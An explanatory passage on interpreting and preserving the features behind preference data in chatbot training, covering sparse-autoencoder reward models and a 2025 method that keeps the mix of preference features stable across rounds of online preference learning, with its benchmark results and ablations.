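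A principle that predicts people's choices isn't necessarily the reason for them. The language model proposes explanations that look plausible, much as the observers did in the experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe. If the polite answers were also the longer ones, "select the more polite output" could accurately predict the choices of people who cared only about length. The paper notes that different lists of principles can explain the same data.

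Other methods find the features before anyone proposes a reason for preferring one response to another. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a language model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. GPT-4o describes each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds features without using preference labels, so biases in those labels don't influence the choice of features. Its preference models performed about as well as those of Go and colleagues with the same number of features, and better with more.

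### Keeping the mix of preferences stable

Recovered features can also show when training narrows what a chatbot does. In online preference learning, the chatbot writes new answers, a reward model or the chatbot itself picks the better ones, and the chatbot trains on those picks. If the picks slightly favor detailed answers, the chatbot writes more detailed answers each round.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep the original mix. They start from 10,000 pairs of answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. The preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, although the paper calls them human. GPT-4o labels the likely reasons for each preference on five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each dimension has five options, which for style include clarity and conciseness. A classifier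 then learns to predict these labels from the user's instruction alone.

The classifier's predictions don't exactly match the mix of features in the original pairs, so the method adjusts them. Suppose conciseness was the deciding style feature in 30% of the original pairs, but the classifier gives it probabilities of 20% and 10% for two new instructions. The adjustment might raise these to 38% and 22%, which average 30% and keep the same order. The method then draws a feature for each instruction, and GPT-4o turns the features into a system prompt, which tells the chatbot what kind of answer to write.

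After four rounds of 5,000 instructions each, the chatbot won 15.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length. Two other online methods reached 13.1% and 14.2%. The chatbot's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 and 2,412 for the other two methods. On a test of whether the model prefers harmless answers, its accuracy rose from 47% to 73%, while accuracy fell with the other two methods.

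Preserving the mix wasn't enough to produce these gains. With one system prompt per instruction instead of two different ones, the win rate was only 10.8%, lower than for either competitor, because the pairs of answers were too similar to learn much from. Without the adjustment to the classifier's predictions, it was 12.5%, so the method needed both the different prompts and the adjustment.

Keeping the original mix also keeps any flaws in the original preferences. If GPT-4's ratings too often favored an answer for its formatting, the method will preserve that bias through every round. A builder should therefore inspect the recovered features first and decide which ones should keep their share.
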